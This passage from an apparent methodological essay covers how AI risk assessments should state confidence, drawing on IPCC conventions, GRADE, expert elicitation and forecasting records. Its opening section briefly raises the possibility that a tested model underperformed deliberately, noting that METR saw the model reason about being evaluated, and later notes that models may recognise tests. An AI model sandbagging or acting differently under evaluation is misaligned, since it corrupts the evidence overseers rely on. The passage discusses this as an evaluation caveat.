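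METR therefore based its judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. This reasoning is sensible but has weaknesses. It assumes that the best existing systems are well short of automating AI research. The trend is a poor guide to a sudden jump, which is one of the things a test should detect. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing. Cheating would probably have inflated them, which would make METR's conclusion safer, but deliberate underperformance would have lowered them, and METR saw the model reason about being evaluated.

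The conditions of publication also affect how much readers can rely on the judgement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR writes that this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions. It also writes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

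Someone writing a chapter on the economic effects of automated research might still reduce all this to "independent testing found that the model cannot automate AI research". It would be more accurate to write that METR judged this from OpenAI's test scores and the general trend, after its own measurements gave estimates from 11 to more than 270 hours. The sentence also needs to name the threshold METR considered, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches even the lower threshold, High, for self-improvement. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

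The case also weakens Bengio and colleagues' argument about longer tasks. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's figures aren't directly comparable, because they describe tasks that a model completes half the time. But even the most cautious estimate was 11 hours, so failure on long tasks was weaker evidence against loss of control in June 2026 than it had been six months earlier.

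### The weakest link

Authors who have only confidence levels can't do any of these calculations, because the IPCC's levels have no numerical values. Jebeile and Drouet (2014), in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, object that combining confidence with likelihood mixes "distinct and conflicting methodologies". They ask whether formal theories of rational belief could justify using both.

Climate scientists have a convention for stating confidence in a conclusion that depends on a chain of steps. The *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) advises authors to give each step its own level of confidence and then assess confidence in the combined result, which will generally be "similar to or weaker than the weakest step".

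One example is the effect of carbon dioxide on coral reefs. Basic physics and chemistry show that rising carbon dioxide in the air makes seawater more acidic and lowers its concentration of carbonate ions. Experiments show that corals then build their skeletons more slowly, but these results vary more, partly because of the corals' genes and earlier environment. In the field, researchers found that skeleton growth had declined across more than 300 coral colonies on the Great Barrier Reef, but the sea had also become warmer, so they couldn't attribute the whole decline to acidity. The conclusion that carbon dioxide slows coral growth is therefore less certain than either the change in seawater chemistry or the corals' response to it.

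The convention gives a valid upper limit, because a conclusion that needs every step can't be more probable than its least probable step. This is also why the upper bound for the three 80% claims was 80%. But the limit can be far too high as an estimate. Ten independent steps at 90% each give a conclusion with a probability of about 35%, while a writer who copied the weakest step would report 90%. Confidence in the conclusion can safely be called "similar to" confidence in the weakest step only when that step is much weaker than all the others.

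Agreement can shrink along a chain of steps in the same way. Suppose 70% of experts accept each of three steps. If a different 30% reject each step, only 10% accept all three. An editor who sees fairly high agreement in every chapter could easily claim fairly high agreement on the conclusion, even when few experts hold it.

Strong evidence for every step doesn't make the conclusion probable. If good data put each of three conditional probabilities between 75% and 85%, the probability of the conclusion is between 42% and 61%. The writers can correctly report "high confidence" in that range, but using the phrase for the event itself would badly mislead readers, because the event is only about as likely as not.

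The convention also doesn't apply to separate lines of evidence for the same claim. If a laboratory experiment and a survey of real incidents both suggest that chatbots help fraudsters, the case is stronger than with either source alone, provided the two don't share a flaw. Authors should check whether the conclusion requires all of the findings or whether any one would be enough to support it. If it requires all of them, authors can cap their confidence at that of the weakest step, name that step in the text, and go lower when several steps are doubtful.

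### Scenarios as conditional claims

Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, which arise from many small changes affecting one another over years rather than from a short series of events. For these risks, a chapter team can describe a few possible futures and estimate the effects in each. Each estimate is a conditional claim that if AI develops in a certain way, employment will change in a certain way.

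Bengio and colleagues already state the assumptions behind some of their findings. For example, they expect milder effects on jobs if AI systems remain narrow, improve gradually and spread slowly. Economists who disagree about how probable those conditions are could still accept that claim. However, Bengio and colleagues don't state the assumptions behind their prediction that AI will likely automate many cognitive tasks.

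The next table shows how far the assumptions can matter. Two teams agree completely about the chance that office employment falls by a tenth before 2035 in each of four scenarios, but disagree about how probable the scenarios are. (All the figures are invented.)

| AI progress | Chance of the fall in this scenario | Team A's probability for the scenario | Team B's probability for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
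| Stalls | 2% | 30% | 5% |
| Slows | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Continues at its current pace | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Speeds up sharply | 70% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall chance of the fall | | 16% | 42% |

Each team multiplies the two probabilities in every row and adds the results. The totals, 16% and 42%, differ because the teams disagree about the speed of AI progress, but a reader who saw only the totals would assume that they disagreed about economics. Settling the matter requires looking at forecasts of capabilities, and another study of office employment would not help.

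If the teams can't defend any probabilities for the scenarios, they can still publish the column they agree on, but they then have to say that the overall chance could be anywhere from 2% to 70%. Calling all four scenarios "plausible" doesn't narrow that range, and it may lead readers to treat them as equally probable, which would give an overall chance of 28%.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a chain that runs from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a software flaw, the disruption of critical infrastructure and finally harm to society. The detail makes the danger easier to imagine, but each added step can only lower the scenario's probability. Because harm could also happen in other ways, the probability of one scenario underestimates the probability of harm in general. A team that describes a single attack on a power grid in its chapter should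 give the probability of that attack separately from the probability of any serious attack on the grid.

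## Confidence in policy chapters and in decisions to release a model

After estimating how likely a harm is, an assessment usually discusses what could prevent it. The writers then have to judge how much it would reduce the harm if, for example, a government made developers test their models or a company blocked questions about dangerous viruses. That judgement normally deserves less confidence than the finding that the harm can happen, even when both chapter teams are equally careful.

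### Why it is hard to show that a measure works

One confirmed case is enough to show that a harm can happen. A year without a successful attack is much weaker evidence that a new safeguard works, because there might have been no successful attack that year anyway. Suppose that attackers would succeed about once in ten years without the safeguard. Even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be a 90% chance of no successful attack in one year and a 37% chance of none in ten years. The chance would fall to 5% only after 30 years, and by then the AI systems in question would be long out of use.

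Measures against frequent harms are easier to study because researchers can compare places with and without them, but their effects may differ from place to place. *Evidence synthesis methods to enhance climate policy evaluation for IPCC assessments* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, 2024) found more than 4,000 evaluations of carbon pricing, which makes polluters pay for their greenhouse gas emissions. At least 17 of the 21 pricing schemes in its statistical review had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. A country planning a new scheme can therefore be fairly confident that emissions will fall, but much less confident about by how much. The reasons a price works also vary in importance between industries and countries.

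The evidence on AI policy is far thinner. The United Nations panel writes that the governance instruments already in use "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". This does not show that the instruments fail. If a government has never measured the effect of a rule, the only accurate statement is "we don't know whether it works", because the rule could have a large effect or none.

The word "works" can also include a value judgement, because it can mean either that a measure has an effect or that the effect justifies the measure's drawbacks. Two officials could agree on how far age checks would reduce children's use of companion chatbots and still disagree about introducing them, because adults would have to identify themselves too. More research would not settle that disagreement. If a chapter states "medium confidence that age checks work", readers cannot tell whether the writers doubt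 that the checks have an effect or that the effect justifies the drawbacks.

### How GRADE rates an effect

Medicine has a widely used method for keeping these two judgements apart, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 110 organisations that write guidelines endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A panel first rates how far it trusts the estimated effect of a treatment, then grades its recommendation separately. GRADE users call the first rating the certainty of the evidence, and it corresponds closely to what an AI risk assessment calls confidence.

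*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts the rating at "high" for evidence from randomised trials and at "low" for evidence from other studies of treatments. Without random assignment, the people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully correct for. Doctors learned this from hormone therapy after the menopause. Observational studies had suggested that it protected the heart, but the women who took it also tended to be healthier and better off. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped testing a combined hormone treatment early because the harms outweighed the benefits.

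Panels then look for five reasons to lower the rating. All five occur in research on AI safeguards.

| Reason to lower the rating | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study push its result in one direction | Graders know which answers came from the model with the safeguard |
| Inconsistency | Studies give different results for no clear reason | A filter stops most attacks in one laboratory and few in another |
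| Indirectness | The people, measure or outcome differ from those in the question | Students play the part of criminals |
| Imprecision | There are too few data to tell a useful effect from none | Testers try only ten attacks |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | A developer reports only the tests its safeguard passed |

Guyatt and colleagues tell panels to be suspicious of a body of small studies funded by industry. Their rule for combining good and flawed studies would suit an AI chapter that has both independent tests and a developer's own. If the good studies provide substantial evidence and agree with the flawed ones, the panel uses all of them and doesn't lower the rating because of bias. If the results differ in an important way, it uses only the good studies. If most of the evidence comes from flawed studies, the panel usually lowers the rating.

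A panel may also raise its confidence in the findings of a well-conducted study without random assignment when the effect is large, or when a bigger dose produces a bigger effect. For example, if each additional hour of staff training was associated with fewer successful phishing attacks across hundreds of firms, that pattern would be harder to explain away than a simple difference between firms with and without training.

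The result is one of four levels. The definitions below come from *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a plan for writing dietary guidelines. The standard wording comes from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews.

| Level | What the panel believes about the estimate | Wording for a measure that lowers a risk |
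|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to it | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | "very uncertain" |

Because the wording changes with the confidence level, a reader who sees only the main sentence still gets the warning. However, "probably" would be a bad choice in an assessment with a likelihood scale. Here it means moderate confidence in the size of an effect, but most readers would take it for a probability.

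GRADE still depends on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review team that counted a study as seriously flawed if it had one major problem, another that required two and a third that required three. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable. Two panels can therefore reach different ratings from the same studies, but each has to write down its rule, so a critic can see where the panels disagreed.

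An exception in GRADE helps explain why writers can sometimes be more confident about a risk than about a remedy. A series of cases without a comparison group is almost always rated "very low" as evidence of benefit, but it can give high certainty about a harm that only treated people can suffer. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Hardly anyone has either problem in a given month without the examination, so the researchers needed no comparison group.

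Some AI harms, such as an agent deleting a company's files, can be attributed to AI without studying companies that don't use agents. A complete record of such incidents, together with the number of tasks agents carried out, would give a well-founded rate. Phishing is harder to attribute to AI because criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they had chatbots. Even a complete count of incidents can't show how many a safeguard prevented.

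### How GRADE separates advice from evidence

*Core GRADE 7* explains that a panel makes a strong recommendation when a treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh its undesirable ones, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. A doctor can assume that nearly all informed patients would choose a strongly recommended treatment. Most would also choose a conditionally recommended one, but a minority would decline it, usually because they have different values or preferences.

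A recommendation can be conditional even when confidence in the effect is high. Suppose excellent trials showed that age checks halved the time children spend with companion chatbots. The advice might still have to be conditional because people disagree about privacy.

Making a strong recommendation with low confidence is more controversial. Panels that write medical guidelines should generally avoid it, since someone who is unsure how much a treatment helps will rarely be sure that it does more good than harm. But MAGICapp's guide *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025) lists five exceptions. In all five, the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

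In an emergency, a panel can make an exception and strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, a table taken from guidance by Andrews and colleagues (2013), gives the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. The evidence for giving plasma or vitamin K is weak, but waiting for better evidence could kill the patient. A panel can also strongly advise against a treatment on weak evidence if the treatment might cause catastrophic harm.

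This last case is the most similar to releasing a powerful AI model, but doctors have seen many suspected side effects and know roughly how often such suspicions turn out to be right. AI developers have no comparable record, so they can't easily tell a reasonable precaution from an excessive one.

The two international reports on AI could adopt GRADE's method for rating evidence without its method for making recommendations. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the United Nations panel has a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Both can still rate the certainty of the evidence for a policy's effects, list the policy's costs and say who would bear them. Governments would then weigh the effects against the costs.

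### The climate procedure applied to AI safety frameworks

Climate researchers have begun to combine GRADE with the IPCC's scale. Miersch and colleagues note that authors find the scale hard to apply and often state a level of confidence from expert judgement, without a process that others could repeat. Ordinary literature reviews add to the problem because, according to the briefing for the IPCC workshops, they often lack a written search plan, overlook work published outside journals and do too little to check the quality of studies.

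The preprint recommends a procedure that starts from systematic reviews, is for quantitative studies of policies already in force, and requires authors to record their reasoning. It offers no new estimate of what climate policies achieve. Miersch and Minx had earlier set out four steps in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*: define a specific question, summarise the evidence in a fixed structure, rate its certainty in line with the IPCC's principles, and write a traceable account.

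They refined these steps with IPCC authors and concluded that the steps may help authors justify their ratings. A stronger test would be to give several teams the same studies and check whether their ratings agree more often when they use the procedure. The evidence is better for the procedure's starting point, the systematic review. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt's reviews of carbon pricing produced several findings that earlier IPCC reports had missed.

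Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, a measure from Bengio and colleagues' chapter on risk management, show how the four steps might work for AI. In these documents, developers describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable, often by promising specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

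The question "Do safety frameworks work?" is too vague for a confidence rating. A chapter team could instead rate the claim that developers with a published framework are more likely than those without one to add safeguards before releasing a model that might help novices make biological weapons. This claim specifies which developers to compare and on what outcome. Whether the safeguards then prevent any harm needs a separate rating.

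The evidence in favour is a handful of cases. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help. Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. These companies did what a framework is supposed to make them do. But companies already worried about biological weapons are more likely to write a framework, and might have added the safeguards without one. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could also explain their decisions. Outsiders learn mainly about the cases that companies choose to describe, which will tend to be the ones where they followed the framework.

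On GRADE's rules, this evidence starts at "low" because nobody assigned frameworks to companies at random. The lack of a comparison group takes it down to "very low". There is no measured effect that could be large enough to move it up again. In the IPCC's terms the evidence is limited, and the team would have to judge agreement among experts separately. It could write:

> The effect of published safety frameworks on developers' use of safeguards is very uncertain. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests, but these cases do not show what the companies would have done without a framework.

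The traceable account should list the cases, the starting confidence level, the reason for lowering it, and what would change the rating. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. Researchers could compare what developers did before and after such a law, and check whether developers not covered by it also changed what they did.

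Other parts of the claim are much easier to test. A developer can send the same dangerous requests to a model with and without a filter, in random order, and count how many get useful answers in each case. That experiment could support high confidence that the filter blocks those requests. A policy chapter should rate confidence in this result separately from the "very uncertain" part, because a single low rating for "safety frameworks" would hide what researchers understand quite well.

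### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers often present test results, a risk rating and a release decision within a few pages of a system card or risk report. These need different kinds of support. A test result shows what the model did under certain conditions. A risk rating also depends on who will use the model, what safeguards they will face and how bad the harm would be. The release decision depends on all of this and on the expected benefits, including the developer's own revenue. A reader can therefore accept every test result and still think the developer should have waited.

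The phrase "cannot rule out" describes a decision rule under which a developer adds safeguards unless it is confident that a model is below a danger threshold. When tests are inconclusive, the developer adds safeguards under this rule, but would not under a rule that required confidence that the model was above the threshold.

The arithmetic shows why the cautious rule can be sensible. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $20 million a year, and a model with the dangerous capability would cause $1 billion of damage a year on average, half of which the safeguards would prevent. If the model has the capability, the safeguards save $500 million. They are worth their cost whenever the probability of the capability is above 20/500, or 4%. A developer that puts the probability at 10% should therefore add them, although it believes that the model is probably harmless. (All these figures are invented,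 and the calculation counts only money.)

If the developer applied the stricter safeguards to 20 models, each with a 10% chance of having the capability, about two of them would have it. An official who took the safeguards as proof of danger would be wrong about the other roughly 18. A critic who later called those false alarms would also be wrong, because the developer never claimed that they were dangerous.

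This wording is easy to misread because it draws attention to the danger, and because taking precautions looks like an admission that the danger is real. A newspaper can turn "we could not rule out that the model would help novices" into "company admits that its model could help make bioweapons" without inventing anything, and most readers will then take it as a finding about the model.

The trigger can also depend more on the test than on the model. In the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, a clean result lowered that chance to 2.4% after a good test and 11% after a poor one. With a threshold of 4%, the developer would add safeguards only after the poor test, although the model is the same in both cases. As models get better at recognising tests, developers may write "cannot rule out" more often even if the models are no more dangerous.

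Taken literally, the rule applies to every model, since no finite number of tests can bring a probability down to zero. A developer could use the phrase for any model it would rather restrict and ignore it for one it would rather sell. To prevent this, the developer has to state in advance what probability is low enough, for example: "We add these safeguards unless we put the probability of the capability below 4%."

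### OpenAI's designation and Anthropic's ratings

According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, the company made the firmer claim that Astra was its first model at that level. The restrictions came more than three weeks before the designation, as they should under a precautionary rule.

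Reading the August statement as a finding would have turned out to be right about Astra, but reading Anthropic's statement on Claude Opus 4 the same way would have gone beyond the evidence. An assessment that covers both companies should keep the two kinds of statement apart and date them. For example, "OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical from August and designated it Critical in September" preserves the change in confidence that "OpenAI found Astra to be Critical" leaves out.

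OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber capabilities. The release does not contradict the designation, because "Critical" describes what the model can do, while the danger to the public also depends on who can get it to do those things. Saying that the restrictions are good enough is a claim that a measure works, and it needs its own evidence.

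Anthropic's system cards instead rated the *risk*, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's "Critical" is a rating of capability, so the difference between it and Opus 5.5's "low" doesn't show that Astra is far more dangerous.

The words in the two Anthropic ratings specify neither a probability nor a severity, so the ratings are harder to compare with each other than they look. None of the IPCC, American, British or EFSA likelihood scales includes "low risk", and it can't simply be translated into "unlikely", because an improbable harm can still be a high risk if it is severe enough. Without figures, a change from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise in probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, or from 1% to 2%.

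The reason the rating rose also matters. A newer model may be more capable, in which case a regulator would want better safeguards. More people may be using it for more sensitive work, in which case the regulator would perhaps want limits on use. The developer may also have become less sure of its tests and raised the rating to allow for that, in which case the regulator would want better tests. At most, the two ratings can show that the company thinks the risk went up, and only if both refer to the same harm, period and conditions of use. They can't show how Anthropic's "low" compares with another developer's.

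A developer could avoid most of these problems in a few sentences. For example, it might write (with invented figures): "We estimate a 0.1–1% chance that this model will cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year of release. Our estimate for the previous model was 0.05–0.5%. We have low confidence in both estimates, because the models may have recognised some of our tests. We are releasing the new model because we consider this risk acceptable given the model's expected benefits." Readers could then make clear whether they are challenging the estimate, the evidence or the decision.

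### Acting on weak evidence

The best argument for acting early is that some harms are irreversible, while many precautions can be undone. A developer that adds a filter in March can remove it in June, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after releasing them for anyone to download. It therefore makes sense to accept more correctable mistakes, such as adding an unnecessary filter, to avoid irreversible ones.

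Waiting also produces less evidence than people tend to assume, because studies of AI models go out of date quickly. For rare catastrophes, the only conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. A government that insists on high confidence before acting on such a risk has in effect decided not to act.

But in AI policy, a government may be unsure both whether a danger exists and whether its rule would reduce it. The warfarin patient, by contrast, is in obvious trouble, and doctors understand how vitamin K acts on the blood. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI capability exists and, if it does, a 30% chance that a proposed rule would prevent its misuse. The rule then has only a 3% chance of preventing any misuse, but it is certain to impose burdens. Advocates who stress how terrible the harm would be often leave out the chance that the rule would work.

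Precautions also harm people, although the harm is harder to see. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will stop some people who work on vaccines. Keeping a strong cybersecurity model from the public may slow attackers, but it also slows the people who repair software. We cannot rule out that many safety measures will lead to deaths, so being unable to rule out a harm is not enough to settle a decision. An ineffective rule can also give false reassurance, and it is hard to remove once entrenched.

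The confidence required for an action therefore has to depend on what the action costs. In the earlier example, a 4% probability justified safeguards that cost $20 million. Suppose that withholding the model altogether would prevent the whole $1 billion of damage but cost $400 million. This would be worthwhile only if the probability of the capability were above 40%. At 10%, the developer should add the safeguards and release the model. The same weak evidence can justify the safeguards without justifying withholding the model, so it makes little sense to argue about whether it is "enough" before naming the action.

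Some harms, such as a pandemic, are too large and too uncertain to put a credible figure on, so the calculation is less useful for them. A government may reasonably demand expensive precautions against such harms even when their probability is low. It should then say openly that it based the decision on the severity of the harm, and leave the confidence rating as low as the evidence requires. It also helps to attach a date to the measure and to state in advance what result would end it. For a filter on biology questions, that result could be a trial in which novices using the unfiltered model did no better than novices using a search engine.

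## Calibrating the authors' judgements

A government that weighs a 4% chance of disaster against the cost of a filter is relying on the judgement of whoever estimated the 4%. A chapter team can follow a shared scale perfectly and still mislead its readers if the things it calls 90% likely happen only 60% of the time. Researchers can measure this error and partly correct it, but their methods work much better for forecasts of next year's test scores than for forecasts of catastrophes.

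### Scoring a team's claims

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 1 for someone who is always certain and wrong.

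Suppose a team states ten claims at 90% and six prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the score, which is the average over the ten claims, is 0.33. If the team had stated 60% for all ten, it would have had a better (lower) score of 0.24.

| Probabilities for ten claims, of which six prove true | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 |
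| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four prove true) and 40% for the other five (two prove true) | 0.20 |

The overconfident team scored worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Stating 60% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers see which claims to rely on, so it scores only slightly better than always answering 50%. The team in the last row is just as well calibrated and can also tell its stronger claims from its weaker ones. Because the errors are squared, people can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

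Ten claims are a short record, but they can be enough to raise the suspicion that a team is overconfident. If the team's 90% confidence in each claim were justified and the claims were independent, six or fewer would prove true only about 1% of the time. But claims in an AI assessment are rarely independent, so four failures may result from one mistake.

Nobody can score a vague claim, so a chapter team that wants a track record has to include some claims readers can check by the next edition.

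### Private estimates and discussion

Authors who settle on a probability in a meeting tend to stay close to the first number anyone mentions. Structured elicitation reduces this problem with a fixed procedure. A full version has six steps:

1. The organisers write questions that have a single correct answer, with a date, a place and a unit.
2. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
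3. Each expert privately answers the real questions.
4. The organisers show everyone's answers under code names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
5. Each expert privately gives a revised answer.
6. The organisers combine the answers by a rule they chose in advance.

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate", "Aggregate") centres on a discussion between two private rounds of estimates, and its basic form has no seed questions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. To estimate the probability of an event, each person gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with it tend to stay too close to it. The organisers hold back past data until after the first round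 so that people don't all start from the same figure.

For a quantity, such as the number of attacks in a year, each person also states how sure they are that the true value is in their range. The organisers then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, by stretching or shrinking them around the best guess. If someone's best guess is 20 and she is 60% sure the value is between 10 and 40, her 80% range runs from about 7 to 47. She can change the converted range in the second round if it doesn't match what she believes.

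The discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal where people have read the question differently, not to reach consensus. In one exercise, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one estimated 0.5 or fewer per two-minute survey tow, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

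The improvement was very large, but it might not have been enough to base a decision on. Marine scientists treat 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so the revised average still indicated an outbreak when there was none. Using the median would also have limited the effect of the first-round outlier without any discussion, but nobody would have learned why that person disagreed.

The starfish question came from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, in which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested 76 participants with 14 questions about the reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Large assessments choose authors largely by reputation, which may still indicate who understands the literature but is a poor guide to whose probabilities to trust.

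In the first round, the averaged best guesses of most of the eight randomly assigned groups were at least as accurate as the typical individual's. But the groups were as overconfident as the individuals, and both gave 80% ranges that contained the truth only 69% of the time. After the discussion, 36 of the 44 people who changed a best guess became more accurate overall, and calibration improved too. Every group had a discussion, so the test can't show how much of this improvement would have come from simply thinking again.

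### Weighting experts by their answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

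Cooke's method weights each expert by multiplying two scores. "Statistical accuracy" is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, fit the expected pattern at least as poorly as the expert did. "Informativeness" is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. Experts who score badly may receive no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies, involving 530 experts, that had used the method since 2006. About three-quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level. If assessors accept specialists' 90% ranges without checking them, many of the ranges are therefore likely to be wrong.

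To test the weights, the researchers calculated them from about 80% of the seed questions in each study and tried them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mostly because it produced narrower ranges. Its statistical accuracy was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower ranges may justify that loss of accuracy for someone who needs a precise estimate of food poisoning, but they are less attractive in an AI risk assessment, where an overly narrow range could hide the outcome that matters most.

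The review also found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. With performance weights, the ratio was 1.65. So chapter teams that have no time for seed questions can still ask for ranges instead of single best guesses.

### Whether seed questions predict anything else

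Critics doubt that skill on seed questions carries over to the real ones. An expert may have been tired that morning or happened to know a few of the seed answers. Cooke and colleagues tested whether such accidents explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panels' average statistical accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas chance alone should have produced two or three such studies.

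This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better than others at answering seed questions, but it doesn't show that they are better at the questions the panel was set up to answer. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) acknowledges that researchers can rarely check this directly, because organisations consult experts mainly about things nobody can measure.

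The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The choice of which three questions to leave out could therefore determine whether the result ignored one person's opinion or reflected it entirely.

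The doubt is more serious for AI than for food safety. A microbiologist's seed questions and real questions may both concern contaminated beef. For AI, the natural seed questions are about things like unpublished test scores, while the real ones may be about how criminals or governments will behave in 2030. Someone who follows test results closely could earn a high weight and know little about crime. Unless the seed questions closely resemble the real ones, it would be safer to weight the judgements equally and use the seed questions only to reveal overconfidence.

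### How forecasts about AI have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and scores their predictions, has the most useful record for AI. The institute held a tournament with 169 participants in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had predicted accurately in the past. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

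Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
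| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25. However, the four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are not four separate failures.

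The same participants were far too optimistic about green technology, so forecasters are not timid about technology in general. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon removal. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

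The median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports combining forecasts. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. A chapter team should still calculate what the trend implies before making its own forecast, and explain any difference between the two.

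Experts continued to underestimate AI after 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

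A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so the new model's lead over earlier AI systems as a whole was smaller than the individual scores make it look. The experts clearly got the question wrong, since it was about the best score, but it is harder to tell from 15 problems how far they misjudged the underlying ability.

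These misses also don't prove that the boldest predictions are right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. An expert who predicted 14% when the answer was 33% was too low, but a prediction of 100% would have been further off.

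### The forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

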